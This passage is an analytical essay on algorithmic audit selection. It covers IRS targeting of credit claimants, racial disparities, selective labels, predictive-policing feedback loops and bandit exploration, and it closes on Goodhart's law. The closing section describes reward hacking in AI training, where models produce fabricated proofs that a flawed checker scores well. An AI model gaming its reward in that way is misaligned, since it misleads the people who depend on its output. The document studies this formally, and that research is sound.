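To test other selection rules, Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited EITC claimants as the whole population of claimants. Random audits are thorough, so the researchers knew how much tax each person had underreported and how much of it came from overclaiming three refundable credits: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit and the American Opportunity Tax Credit.

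The researchers ranked the returns in four ways. One oracle ranked them by the true total of underreported tax from any source, and another by the true amount of overclaimed credits alone. Two random forests predicted the same two quantities, using largely the information the IRS has when it chooses whom to audit. The researchers split the data into five parts and trained each model on four to predict the fifth, so no model ranked returns it had learned from.

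In each case they selected the top 1.45 percent of returns, which matches the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. The audit rates by race in the table come from the weighted estimate.

| Selector | Mean underreporting per audit | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, total underreporting | $22,578 | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Oracle, overclaimed credits | $9,595 | 2.31% | 1.23% |
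| Random forest, total underreporting | $10,164 | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Random forest, overclaimed credits | $5,952 | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| IRS audits for 2014 | | 3.00% | 1.04% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total underreporting reverses the racial gap, whether claimants are selected by true values or by predictions. The random forest that predicts overclaimed credits selects Black claimants at 2.6 times the rate of others, while the one that predicts total underreporting selects them at about a quarter of others' rate.

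The target also affects how much unpaid tax the audits find. With perfect knowledge, ranking by total underreporting would find $8.86 billion a year and ranking by overclaimed credits $3.98 billion. If the agency wants to find unpaid tax of every kind, targeting credits would miss $4.88 billion a year. Poor prediction misses about as much, since the forest that predicts total underreporting finds only $4.11 billion. That is still slightly more than ranking by overclaimed credits would find with perfect knowledge.

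This shows what a credit target would do, but it doesn't directly show that the IRS uses one, and the IRS keeps the details of its selection programs confidential. The evidence that it does is circumstantial but fairly strong. About three-quarters of the EITC audits came from the Dependent Database, a program that public documents describe as meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The actual audits also follow predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted total underreporting. And the forest trained on credits produces a racial gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the real gap of 1.96.

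### Credit errors and hidden income

Suppose one claimant lists a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another runs a business and hides enough income to avoid $20,000 of tax and wrongly collect a $2,000 credit. A system that targets overpaid credits ranks the first claimant higher, by $5,000 to $2,000, but one that targets total underreporting ranks the business owner higher, by $22,000 to $5,000.

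Real returns follow this pattern. Most of the money in refundable credits depends on children, so the largest overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer had no right to claim. In the credit oracle's selection, 80 percent of returns had an error about a dependent and 27 percent understated business income. In the total oracle's selection, 27 percent had an error about a dependent and 86 percent understated business income.

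The size of a credit error is also limited. The largest possible EITC for 2014 was $6,143, for a family with three or more children, whereas the tax on hidden income has no limit. The taxpayers selected by the total oracle underreported an average of $22,578, of which $3,909 was overclaimed credits, so a model trained on credits would miss more than four-fifths of what those people owed.

The rates of the two kinds of error differ by race. The random audits found errors about dependents on roughly 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues did not study the reasons, but they suggest that marriage rates matter. People who live with a partner they aren't married to can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to marry. By contrast, large amounts of hidden business income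 are more common among non-Black claimants, who were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be in the top 1 percent of people who hid it.

The credit target also steers the IRS toward cases that are easier to check. An examiner can ask by mail for proof that a child lived at an address, but may need records from a whole year of trading to work out what a business earned.

### What a change of target would cost

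The IRS spends an average of $369.70 in examiner time to audit an EITC return with business gross receipts above $25,000, and $23.09 to audit other EITC returns. If the forest's target were changed from credits to total underreporting, these business returns would rise from 3 to 93 percent of audits. Annual examiner costs would rise from $13 million to $134 million, and detected underreporting from $2.30 billion to $4.11 billion.

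Auditors would therefore find an extra $1.81 billion in unpaid tax for the extra $121 million, or about $15 for each added dollar. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that reducing the racial gap need not conflict with finding unpaid tax efficiently.

That conclusion depends on the IRS having the extra money. Audits chosen using the credit target find about $177 per dollar of examiner time, compared with about $31 for those chosen using the total target. With only $13 million to spend, the IRS could do about 400,000 audits under the credit target but fewer than 40,000 of the more expensive ones. Each of the more expensive audits would have to find an average of about $61,000 to match the $2.30 billion, and even the total oracle's selections average $22,578.

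These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of cheap audits, because they combine the cost of ordinary audits with the findings of thorough ones. The researchers also calculated costs from the hours that examiners spent on the random audits, which came to $263.51 for an ordinary EITC return and $1,110.90 for one with substantial business income. At these costs, audits under the credit target would cost $113 million a year. The same money would pay for about 108,000 audits under the total target, which would need to find an average of about $21,000 each to match the credit target's findings. That is twice the forest's average, but these audits would be the quarter of its cases that it ranked highest, so it is possible.

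The effect on race depends less on the budget. Elzayn and colleagues repeated the comparison with the share of business returns fixed at its actual level, so that the selectors could not shift toward expensive cases. With the total target, the selectors then chose more Black taxpayers than before, but still fewer than with the credit target and fewer than the IRS does.

The simulations count the tax that auditors would recommend, before any appeals and whether or not anyone pays it. They also leave out the effect of audits on later behavior. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that face-to-face audits generally lead people to report more tax afterwards, while audits by mail sometimes lead them to report less. This favors the total target if the IRS would examine business income in person, but may not if the IRS handles these cases by letter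 to save money, an option the agency said in 2023 it would study.

### What the target leaves unexplained

The choice of target does not fully explain the IRS's racial gap. An oracle that ranks by the true amount of overclaimed credits produces a gap of 1.08 percentage points, a little over half of the actual 1.96. The forest with the same target produces a gap of 1.75, so replacing true values with predictions accounts for most of the remaining difference.

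The idea that the model predicts its target well is therefore doubtful here. Of the claimants whom the credit oracle would select, the forest misses 72 percent of the Black ones and 82 percent of the others. Of those whom the oracle would leave alone, it selects 2.24 percent of the Black claimants and 0.89 percent of the others. (Many of these people had still made some error, just not one large enough for the oracle to choose them.)

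The researchers worked out how much each kind of mistake adds to the gap. Let *c* be the rate at which the oracle selects a group, *m* the share of the oracle's choices that the forest misses, and *f* the share of everyone else that the forest selects. With subscripts for Black and non-Black claimants, and *G* for the oracle's gap,

*added gap = (1 − c_N)(f_B − f_N) + c_N(m_N − m_B) − G(m_B + f_B)*

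Unequal rates of wrongly selecting people add 1.33 percentage points, and unequal rates of missing people add 0.13. The last term subtracts 0.80, because a selector that makes many mistakes reproduces less of the oracle's own gap. The net addition is 0.67.

The IRS's own risk measure for children also errs against Black taxpayers more often, wrongly flagging 5 percent of Black claimants and 3 percent of others as likely to have claimed a child they had no right to claim. One possible reason is missing information about fathers. Among returns that claim children for the EITC, the IRS's birth records lack the father's Social Security number for 54 percent of Black taxpayers' returns and 37 percent of others'. Mothers' numbers are missing at about the same rate for both groups. When a father is missing from the record, an automated check is less able to confirm that the child is his. Consistent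 with this, the racial gap in audit rates is largest among unmarried men who claim dependents, at more than 4 percentage points.

Some of this seems fixable without changing the target. When Elzayn and colleagues removed six inputs that were distributed unevenly by race, the credit forest detected about as much as before with a substantially smaller gap. They caution that their model only approximates the IRS's, so removing the same inputs might not help the agency.

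Choosing a target also means choosing whether to predict that a return contains an error or how large the error is. Bryant and Huang (2023), in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*, emphasize this choice, working from an earlier version of the study. They point out that a model trained to find any error treats a $100 error like a $1,000 one. Emily Black and colleagues had already found that predicting amounts brings in more money. But the effect on the racial gap in audit rates depends on which errors count. In the 2024 version, predicting whether there is an error, instead of its size, raises the audit rate for Black taxpayers relative to the rate for others under the total target and lowers it under the credit target. Predicting whether there is an error therefore can't explain the gap that the IRS produces when it looks for overclaimed credits.

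### Health spending in place of health need

A system with the wrong target can do harm even when its predictions are accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. It predicts what each patient will cost in the coming year, and patients above the 97th percentile automatically become candidates for the program. The predictions were about equally accurate for both races. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Spending was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of conditions, so a sicker Black patient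 could have the same score as a healthier White one. The researchers also trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. This is better evidence about a system in use than the tax study could provide, because Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's real scores and knew what it predicted. The algorithm's designers had a practical reason to choose cost, since insurance claims already record it and no single number measures health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a well-measured quantity, so ordinary checks might not have caught the problem.

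### Whether the IRS's target was wrong

Whether a target is wrong depends on the aim. The health systems' stated aim was to find the patients who needed the most care. The IRS's aim is less clear, because politicians have long wanted it to treat policing errors in credits as a goal in itself. The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to keep funding the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. The concern about errors has some basis. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2022, though many resulted from honest mistakes about complicated rules.

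Bryant and Huang partly blame the White House budget office. Under its reading of the payment-integrity law, which they think is wrong, the IRS and the Treasury must report on errors in refundable credits more often and in more detail than on errors that contribute more to the tax gap. Elzayn and colleagues respond more directly to the argument about Congress. They say the law lets the IRS decide how many operational EITC audits to do, and that Congress does not require the agency to put credit errors ahead of other unpaid tax.

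Still, anyone who cares mainly about credit errors has good reason to object to changing the target. The credit forest selects returns that overclaim credits by $5,144 on average, compared with $2,174 for the total forest. With the same number of audits, the IRS would catch less than half as much of the error that Congress complains about. Elzayn and colleagues recommend moving toward total underreporting "at least in part," which would allow for a compromise.

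Based on the averages, someone who prefers the present target would have to think that catching a dollar of overclaimed credit matters at least as much as catching $2.42 of other unpaid tax. This doesn't count the cost of the audits.

The IRS has a practical reason to give credit errors some extra weight, because it can often withhold a disputed credit but has to collect the tax on hidden income afterwards. Suppose it kept every dollar of overclaimed credit and collected 47 percent of the rest, its recent average for individual audits. The total forest's selections would then bring in about $5,930 each and the credit forest's about $5,520. But audits chosen under the total target also take more examiner time. The extra time costs about $310 per audit at the rate for ordinary audits and $760 at the rate for thorough ones, which would use up most or all of the $410 lead.

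## The view that the system cannot learn about cases it never examines

Elzayn and colleagues could compare two targets only because the IRS had audited some EITC claimants at random, including people nobody suspected. Most agencies have no such data. A benefits office that investigates 2 percent of its claims learns nothing about the other 98 percent, and it has to train its next model on the 2 percent. Some researchers think this gap keeps a system on familiar cases, since it never gets evidence that other cases would be better to investigate.

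### Outcomes that exist only for chosen cases

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) deals with data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Its main example is bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, faced this problem when they compared an algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions, because the data on later crimes covered only the defendants whom judges had released.

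Examined and unexamined cases can differ in ways that appear in the data, such as age or income, and a model can partly adjust for those differences. They can also differ in ways that only the decision-maker saw. Suppose auditors select some plumbers' returns because of odd handwritten notes that never enter the database. Audited plumbers will then have a higher rate of violations than plumbers in general, and a model that uses only occupation will overestimate the risk for plumbers as a group.

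*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Say two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. Researchers start with the 90 released by the lenient judge and remove the 10 that the model rates riskiest. They then count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court, which is on record because all of them were released, and compare that with the count for the strict judge's 80. But the method can only test a model that is stricter than the most lenient judge. For audits, it could test a model that opens fewer cases than the busiest examiner, but it would not help with returns that no examiner opens.

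*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) fills in missing outcomes in the training data where experts nearly always make the same decision, by assuming the outcome their agreement implies. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know something about the outcome. For tax audits, it would mean assuming that the returns nobody examines are honest, which is the belief in dispute. Researchers are still working on this problem for AI systems, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses newer statistical methods for it.

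Training a model on selective labels can reverse a past bias instead of entrenching it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that, under some conditions, the more biased a decision-maker was against a group, the more a model trained on those decisions favors that group. Suppose police stop one group of pedestrians on weak suspicion and find contraband in 10 percent of stops, and stop another group only on strong suspicion and find it in 30 percent. A model trained on these stops will rate the first group as less risky, and an agency that followed the model would stop that group less often. Whether past choices reinforce themselves therefore depends on what the model learns from them, particularly whether it learns a rate per stop or a number of records.

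### Two districts and one patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a system that learns from the number of records. In its model, one police officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime on record, colored by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that color. Ideally, each district would get a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

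If the two districts have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this, and the share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. With 10 balls of each color at the start, A's eventual share has a 95 percent chance of falling between 29 and 71 percent. With one ball of each color, every split is equally likely.

If the rates differ, let *λ_A* and *λ_B* be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each district, and *n_A* and *n_B* the numbers of balls. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

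*λ_A·n_A / (λ_A·n_A + λ_B·n_B)*

when it ought to be *λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)*. A district with more balls gets more patrols, which produce more balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to the district with more crime, even if the rates are 10 and 11 percent.

With rates that close, the long-run result takes a very long time to appear. The table shows the average path, ignoring chance, starting from 10 balls of each color, with a crime rate of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B.

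| Patrols so far | Share of patrols going to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 59% |
| 100,000 | 64% |
| 1 million | 69% |

B has 52 percent of the crime, so the officer is already patrolling it too much after 1,000 patrols. But at one patrol a day, B's share of patrols would take 27 years to reach 59 percent. Over any period that matters to a police department, early luck would distort the patrols more than this drift would.

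The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when old records fade. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They started the urn with the 609 and 379 incidents police had recorded there, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district, which had 56.7 percent of the two districts' crime.

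They propose that an officer who finds a crime should draw a second ball, and add a ball for the crime only if the second ball belongs to the other district. If *x* is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding an A ball on a given day is *x·λ_A·(1 − x)*, and the chance for a B ball is *(1 − x)·λ_B·x*. Both contain the factor *x(1 − x)*, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, *λ_A* to *λ_B*, and the urn converges to each district's true share of crime.

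For example, suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and the other 10 to B, and the crime rate is 10 percent in both districts. The officer finds about 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. Dropping 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's leaves an average of 0.9 records for each district, but it discards more than four-fifths of the evidence. If A gets no patrols at all, there are no records from A to correct.

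Crimes reported by residents also weaken the loop, because they are recorded wherever the officer goes. In the 10 and 11 percent example, if reports and patrol findings count equally, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6 percent of patrols, close to its true 52.4 percent share of crime. For the two Oakland districts, it gives the first about 60 percent of patrols, compared with a true share of 57 percent. These results assume that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, which the researchers doubt. Their simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they included reported crimes. Tax agencies receive similar reports, since employers and banks tell the IRS what they paid people whether or not it audits anyone.

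A system that divided recorded crimes by patrols would avoid the runaway, because 9 crimes in 90 patrols is the same rate as 1 crime in 10. But it could still get stuck with a wrong estimate. In the earlier example of an office with 100 inspector hours, five type B cases had about a one in three chance of producing at most one hit. If the office relied only on the results of such a year, it would estimate B's success rate at 20 percent or less, switch entirely to type A, and never open the type B cases that would have corrected the estimate.

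### Whether real systems have this loop

The IRS's main risk score for individual returns, the Discriminant Function (DIF), mostly avoids this problem because the agency trains the score only on random audits. TIGTA (2009) found that audits became more productive overall when the IRS selected returns with formulas it had updated using random audits.

Later reviews were less favorable. In 2019 TIGTA reported that, in most classes of return, auditing the returns with the highest DIF scores did not produce more additional tax than auditing those with lower scores. It recommended that the IRS find out why, but the IRS disagreed and replied that its random audits support the models. In 2020 TIGTA reported that special projects had shown returns from sole proprietors with no receipts and losses above $100,000 to be more productive to audit than returns chosen by DIF. It also urged the IRS to update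 the scoring models more often. These are signs of weak or outdated predictions, and a feedback loop would not explain them.

The program that selects refundable-credit returns has a different problem. GAO found that the IRS had not updated some of its risk scores since 2001. Without updates, audit findings can't steer those scores toward more of the same cases, but they can't correct errors in the scores either. The feedback loop is more plausible among the planners who use past results to set the number of these audits.

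Policing programs such as PredPol retrain on what patrols find, and some welfare agencies have trained models on their own past investigations. But Ensign and colleagues' evidence of runaway feedback comes from simulations of what would happen in Oakland under their assumptions.

Selective labels also can't explain much of the racial gap in EITC audits. Elzayn and colleagues trained their models only on random audits, which have no selective labels, and the model that predicted overclaimed credits still nearly reproduced the gap.

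### Audit selection as a bandit

The bandit problem is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. With each coin, a gambler earns something and also learns a little about how well that machine pays. A gambler who plays only the machine that looks best may miss a better one, but trying them all wastes coins on bad ones. Exploration means spending some coins, or examining some cases, to learn from them rather than for their expected return.

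Henderson and colleagues tested four ways of handling this trade-off on tax returns. Each method had to find unpaid tax and estimate the average misreporting among all taxpayers, which the IRS needs to measure the tax gap. All four use a random forest to predict the adjustment for each return.

The greedy method audits the returns with the highest predictions. Epsilon-greedy does the same most of the time, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks a return at random. The optimistic method adds a bonus to a return's prediction when the trees in the forest give different predictions for it, because an uncertain return might be valuable. All three methods estimate average misreporting by applying the forest's predictions to everyone.

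The researchers developed the fourth method, adaptive bin sampling, themselves. It can start by selecting a number of the highest-ranked returns. It then converts the remaining predictions to a scale that an adjustable setting makes flatter or steeper, and sorts the returns into bins with similar values. For each further audit, it draws a bin, with riskier bins more likely to be drawn, and picks a return from it at random. Adjusting the setting can move the method from nearly random selection, when the scale is flat, to nearly greedy selection, when it is steep.

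Because every return has a known chance of selection, adaptive bin sampling can use the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, a standard tool of survey statistics. The estimate weights each result by one over its chance of selection:

*estimated total = sum of r_i / p_i over the audited returns*

Here *r_i* is the adjustment found on return *i*, and *p_i* is the chance that the method selects that return. A return with a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times when it is selected and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore right on average, as long as every return has some chance of selection.

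Suppose a town has 10 risky returns and 90 ordinary ones. The tax office audits 5 of the risky ones at random and finds $4,000 on each, and audits 9 of the ordinary ones at random and finds an average of $200. The plain average over its 14 audits is about $1,557, which would imply about $155,700 for the whole town. The weighted estimate doubles the $20,000 found on the risky returns and multiplies the $1,800 found on the ordinary ones by ten, for a total of $58,000.

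The weights also make the estimate sensitive to individual audits. If the audit of one ordinary return had found another $9,000 hidden, the estimated total would have risen by $90,000. Henderson and colleagues limit this effect by setting a minimum chance of selection for each bin. The correction for the police urn follows the same logic as the weights, but it randomly discards records instead of giving them less weight.

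### Good revenue and a biased estimate

Henderson and colleagues ran the test on random audits of returns for 2006 to 2014. Each year a method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Real audits take time, so results arrived a year late. Every method therefore chose at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the test 20 times on different subsets of the data.

In the table, bias is the average difference between the estimates of mean misreporting and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of those estimates across runs. Both are percentages of the true value.

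| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
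| All audits random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The greedy method, which never explores, found the most money, although its lead over every method except random selection was within the margin of error. If not exploring leaves a system stuck on poor cases, it should have found less than the others. However, its estimates for the population were off by an average of 16.4 percent.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that the greedy method explored by accident. Its predictions were often wrong, and the population of returns changed from year to year, so it kept auditing cases much like those a random draw would have picked. They warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough with a larger population and budget. The method also began with two years of random audits. An agency whose data comes only from cases it selected for audit would not have these, so the test doesn't show that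 such an agency could safely skip exploration.

The optimistic method picked people with incomes above $1 million more often than the greedy one did but found no more tax. The forest's errors are larger at high incomes, so the trees' predictions vary more there and the bonus is bigger. The method doesn't distinguish between variation that arises because there are too few such returns in the data and variation that arises because the amounts are erratic. More audits would help only in the first case.

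Adaptive bin sampling had almost no bias, but its estimates varied a lot. At the highest-revenue setting, its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 31 percent, compared with 19 percent for greedy and 10 percent for epsilon-greedy. For the closest single estimate from 600 audits, epsilon-greedy would be the best choice. Henderson and colleagues prefer their own method, adaptive bin sampling, because estimates without a guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public purposes. Larger samples also favor it, because with 15,000 audits instead of 600, the spread should fall to about a fifth of its size, while the bias of a model trained on unrepresentative cases might not fall at all.

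### The burden on honest people

Random audits fall mostly on people who would not otherwise face one, and many of those people have done nothing wrong. In Henderson and colleagues' test, 53.1 percent of random audits found less than $200, compared with 36.5 percent of greedy ones. On a budget of 600 audits, choosing entirely at random would put about 100 more people a year through an audit that changed nothing. The researchers themselves cite earlier work suggesting that such audits can reduce later compliance. (Boning and colleagues found the opposite for randomly audited people as a whole, who paid more tax afterwards, but that average includes those whom the IRS caught.)

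This argument is strong against choosing all audits at random, which nobody proposes, but much weaker against choosing a small share that way. Epsilon-greedy made about a tenth of its choices at random, and its no-change rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than greedy's, or about 11 more no-change audits a year out of 600. It found 5 percent less tax than greedy but cut the bias by more than half. An agency that considers even this unfair can reuse the random audits it already does, as the IRS does for DIF.

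### Evasion that random audits miss

Random selection solves the problem of which cases an agency examines, but auditors can still miss evasion in those cases. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, argue that the IRS's random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, meaning partnerships and other firms whose owners pay the tax on the profits.

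Their data cover 105,167 random audits for 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1 percent. Across most of the income distribution, auditors found that people had failed to report about 4 to 5 percent of their true income. In the top 0.01 percent, the figure was only 0.6 percent, according to an updated version by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025). Taken literally, these figures mean that the richest people are the most honest, and a model trained on these audits would learn not to select them.

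Guyton and colleagues compared the random audits with the IRS's operational audits, which reached 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year. The operational audits alone led to $967 million a year in recommended tax. Even if everyone else in the group had been honest, the group would have underpaid by 1.2 percent of the tax it owed. The random audits implied that it had underpaid by less than 0.05 percent. The random sample is small at that level, so the difference could partly be chance, but the true figure is almost certainly well above 1.2 percent.

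The clearest evidence comes from offshore accounts. After 2008 the United States pressed foreign banks for records and offered leniency to people who came forward, and tens of thousands of taxpayers disclosed accounts they had hidden. The IRS had previously audited, at random, 187 of the people who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011. Examiners found an unreported foreign account in fewer than 5 of those audits, or at best about one in 47. Examiners did not specifically check for foreign accounts before tax year 2009, which explains many of the misses. But after the checks began, the IRS randomly audited 41 people with tax-haven accounts, and examiners again caught fewer than 5.

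In the random audits of individuals, auditors usually accepted the profit that a pass-through business had reported to its owners. They found underreporting by examining the business's own return for only 3.8 percent of taxpayers with such income, even though these businesses supply about 45 percent of the income that the highest earners report. A separate set of 4,515 random audits of S corporations, a common type of pass-through company, found that they had left out 19.5 percent of their true income for 2003 and 2004. The audits of individuals found only 4.6 percent of partnership and S corporation income missing.

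Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people can pay a fixed cost to make their evasion harder to detect. Suppose a shell company costs $50,000 and lowers the tax and penalties a person can expect to pay by 20 percent of the tax they hide. Buying one saves money only for someone who hides more than $250,000 of tax. High earners also face more audits, which gives them another reason to pay for concealment.

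It is uncertain how much the random audits miss. The 2021 version estimated that people in the top 1 percent fail to report 21 percent of their true income, including 6 percentage points of sophisticated evasion that random audits do not detect. It also estimated that they owe 36 percent of all unpaid federal income tax. The 2025 version estimates that, based on random audits, the top 1 percent accounts for 11.4 percent of all unreported income, and that the hidden evasion adds between 9 and 33 percentage points to that share.

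The expected gain from an examination depends on *p*, the chance of a violation, and *d*, the chance of detecting it. Selective labels leave the agency ignorant of *p* in cases it never opens, while offshore evasion makes *d* close to zero even in cases it does open. Exploration helps the agency learn *p* but does not raise *d*. An auditor who misses a hidden account records an adjustment of zero, so the case adds nothing to the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, however large its weight. The results from Henderson and colleagues have the same limitation because they are based on taking random audit findings as the truth.

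For these taxpayers, the cases the IRS selects can be more informative than its random ones, because operational audits include specialized programs for the wealthy. DIF is trained only on random audits, so it learns nothing from those programs. The 2025 version stresses that the limits come from the audit procedures of the time and not necessarily from random selection. Foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts in 2014, and random audits could in principle include the business's own return.

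The IRS has the least evidence to learn from on partnerships. It has no regular program of random audits for pass-through business returns, and it last audited partnerships at random in 1982. This is partly why it had to rely on specialists' advice to choose the large partnerships described earlier. New random audits would show which kinds of partnership deserve attention, but only if examiners could trace income through many tiers of owners. Otherwise, the agency would get more no-change results and still not know whether the partnerships were honest.

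## The view that strong optimization exploits any imperfect measure

Some researchers expect that even an agency with a sensible target and sound data on every kind of case would go wrong if it searched hard enough for high scores. No measure is perfect, so a few cases score well for the wrong reasons, and a thorough search will find them. This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

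Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to lost information. People want an answer to be true, clear, safe and much else, but a reward reduces these qualities to one number, so very different answers can get the same reward. A flawed checker might give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training will favor it. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable, though they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

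### When a proxy is hackable

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it can expect to earn. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward exploitation. Let *J₁* be the return under the proxy reward and *J₂* the return under the true one. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies, *π* and *π′*, for which

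*J₁(π) < J₁(π′)* and *J₂(π) > J₂(π′)*

Switching from *π* to *π′* then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no two policies are related in this way, the proxy is unhackable.

In the tax audits simulated by Black and colleagues, for example, the random forest that predicted errors had a much lower no-change rate than the simpler linear method but found only half as much money. For an agency that wants revenue, the no-change rate is a hackable proxy, and here a more powerful model led to a worse result.

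A proxy can leave something out and still be safe. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. But a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and ignores the kitchen, never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

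That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, every day, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on a random nine days out of ten. The proxy that ignores the kitchen ranks the first robot higher, with 1 point a day against 0.9, even though the owner gets 1 clean room a day from the first and 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward for an action doesn't depend on earlier history. It also assumes that the agent can make any small adjustment to at least one of its policies, as it can if it is free to randomize. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a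 return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and unless two such sums are the same apart from scale and a constant, some small adjustment will raise one and lower the other.

Ruling out policies that score badly on the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the policies near the top. The result changes if the agent has only a finite list of policies that differ in what they do. There is then always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same score, though designers would still have to find it.

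The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but it is little help in predicting whether training will find it. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some behavior leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, but no one needs to worry that training will draw a dishwashing robot away from that behavior. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict."

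*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as a model's behavior before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition for exploitation as

*J(best policy for the proxy) < J(reference policy)*

where *J* is the true return. By this definition, training that helps less than its designers hoped is not exploitation. Training has to leave the agent worse than it was.

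### What a high score is worth

In the simplest model of an imperfect measure, each option's score is its true value *X* plus an unrelated error *Z*. Suppose both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case says an option with score *s* has an expected value of

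*s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))*

If the value and the error have the same variance, the expected value of a top-scoring option is half its score, and the other half is error. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the expected value is a quarter of the score.

This supports the strong view less than it might seem to. Half of a higher score is still more than half of a lower one, so searching harder keeps finding better options, although the disappointment also grows. A harder search gives a worse result only if there is a different kind of error.

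Suppose the value and the error each have a standard deviation of $1,000. The middle column below shows the expected value of the top-scoring option. The last column shows the same quantity when one option in 1,000 is worth nothing but has a fault that adds $50,000 to its score.

| Options searched | Normal errors only | With rare large faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,090 | $1,080 |
| 100 | $1,770 | $1,600 |
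| 1,000 | $2,290 | $840 |
| 10,000 | $2,720 | About $0 |

A search of 100 options will probably miss the few that the measure overrates, but a search of 10,000 will almost certainly select one. A designer who tested the measure only on small searches would think it worked well.

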